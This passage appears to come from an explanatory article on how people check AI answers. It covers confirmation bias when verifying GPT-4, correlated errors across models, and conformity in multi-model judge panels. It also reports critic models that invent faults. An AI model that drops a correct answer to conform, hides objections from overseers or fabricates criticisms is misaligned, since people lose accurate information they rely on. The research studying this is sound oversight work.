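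People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. When participants found no evidence against an answer, they often treated that as confirmation. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

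Part of the rise in confidence may have been reasonable. If an AI is right 75% of the time, and research would expose one in five of its wrong answers without casting doubt on any right ones, then finding nothing wrong should raise confidence from 75% to about 79%, even when the answer is in fact wrong. Confirmation bias would lead people to raise their confidence further than their research justified, or to search mainly for support. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research. Comparing these people with a group that researched the questions without seeing the answer would show how much it steered them.

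The researchers also looked again at a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Bowman and colleagues credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. But on factual questions, people who ended up right had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who ended up wrong (5.6), and those who sent none did best. People may have skipped the chatbot on questions they could already answer. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the figures don't show that cross-examination does harm, but they remove one reason to think it explained the good results.

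### When several models agree

Asking several models can expose an error only if the models make different mistakes. If two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are as closely correlated as those of the two models Shi and colleagues compared (0.60), the second will also be wrong on 68% of the questions the first gets wrong. The reader will see no conflict on those questions because both models will give the same wrong answer. An equally accurate person, whose errors would overlap less with the model's (a correlation of 0.41 in the same study), would contradict the first model on 47% of its errors, compared with 32% for the second model.

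A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, either. In this example, the models would disagree on about 13 of every 100 questions, and each would be right on half of those. A reader who always switched to the second model's answer would correct about six errors and replace about six right answers with wrong ones. To benefit from the disagreement, the reader needs some other way to tell which answer is right. In Shi and colleagues' data, someone who always knew which source to believe would have been right on 78% to 79% of questions when choosing between a person and a model, and on 75% when choosing between the two models. Picking the right answer can be hard, as it was for raters given three candidate answers.

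Letting models discuss a question can also hide a disagreement before anyone sees it. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges and instructed some to start from a true belief and others from a false one. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Agreement among copies of one model may therefore reflect conformity, and a person who sees only the final verdict won't know that a judge had objected.

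A model that criticises another's work avoids this problem because its objections stay visible, but some of them will be false. Jain and colleagues mention a trade-off in the CriticGPT study, in which critics that reported more of the faults in code also tended to invent more of them. A programmer can often settle a false objection by running the code, but someone reading about an unfamiliar point of law may have no such test and could give up a right answer because the objection sounds plausible.
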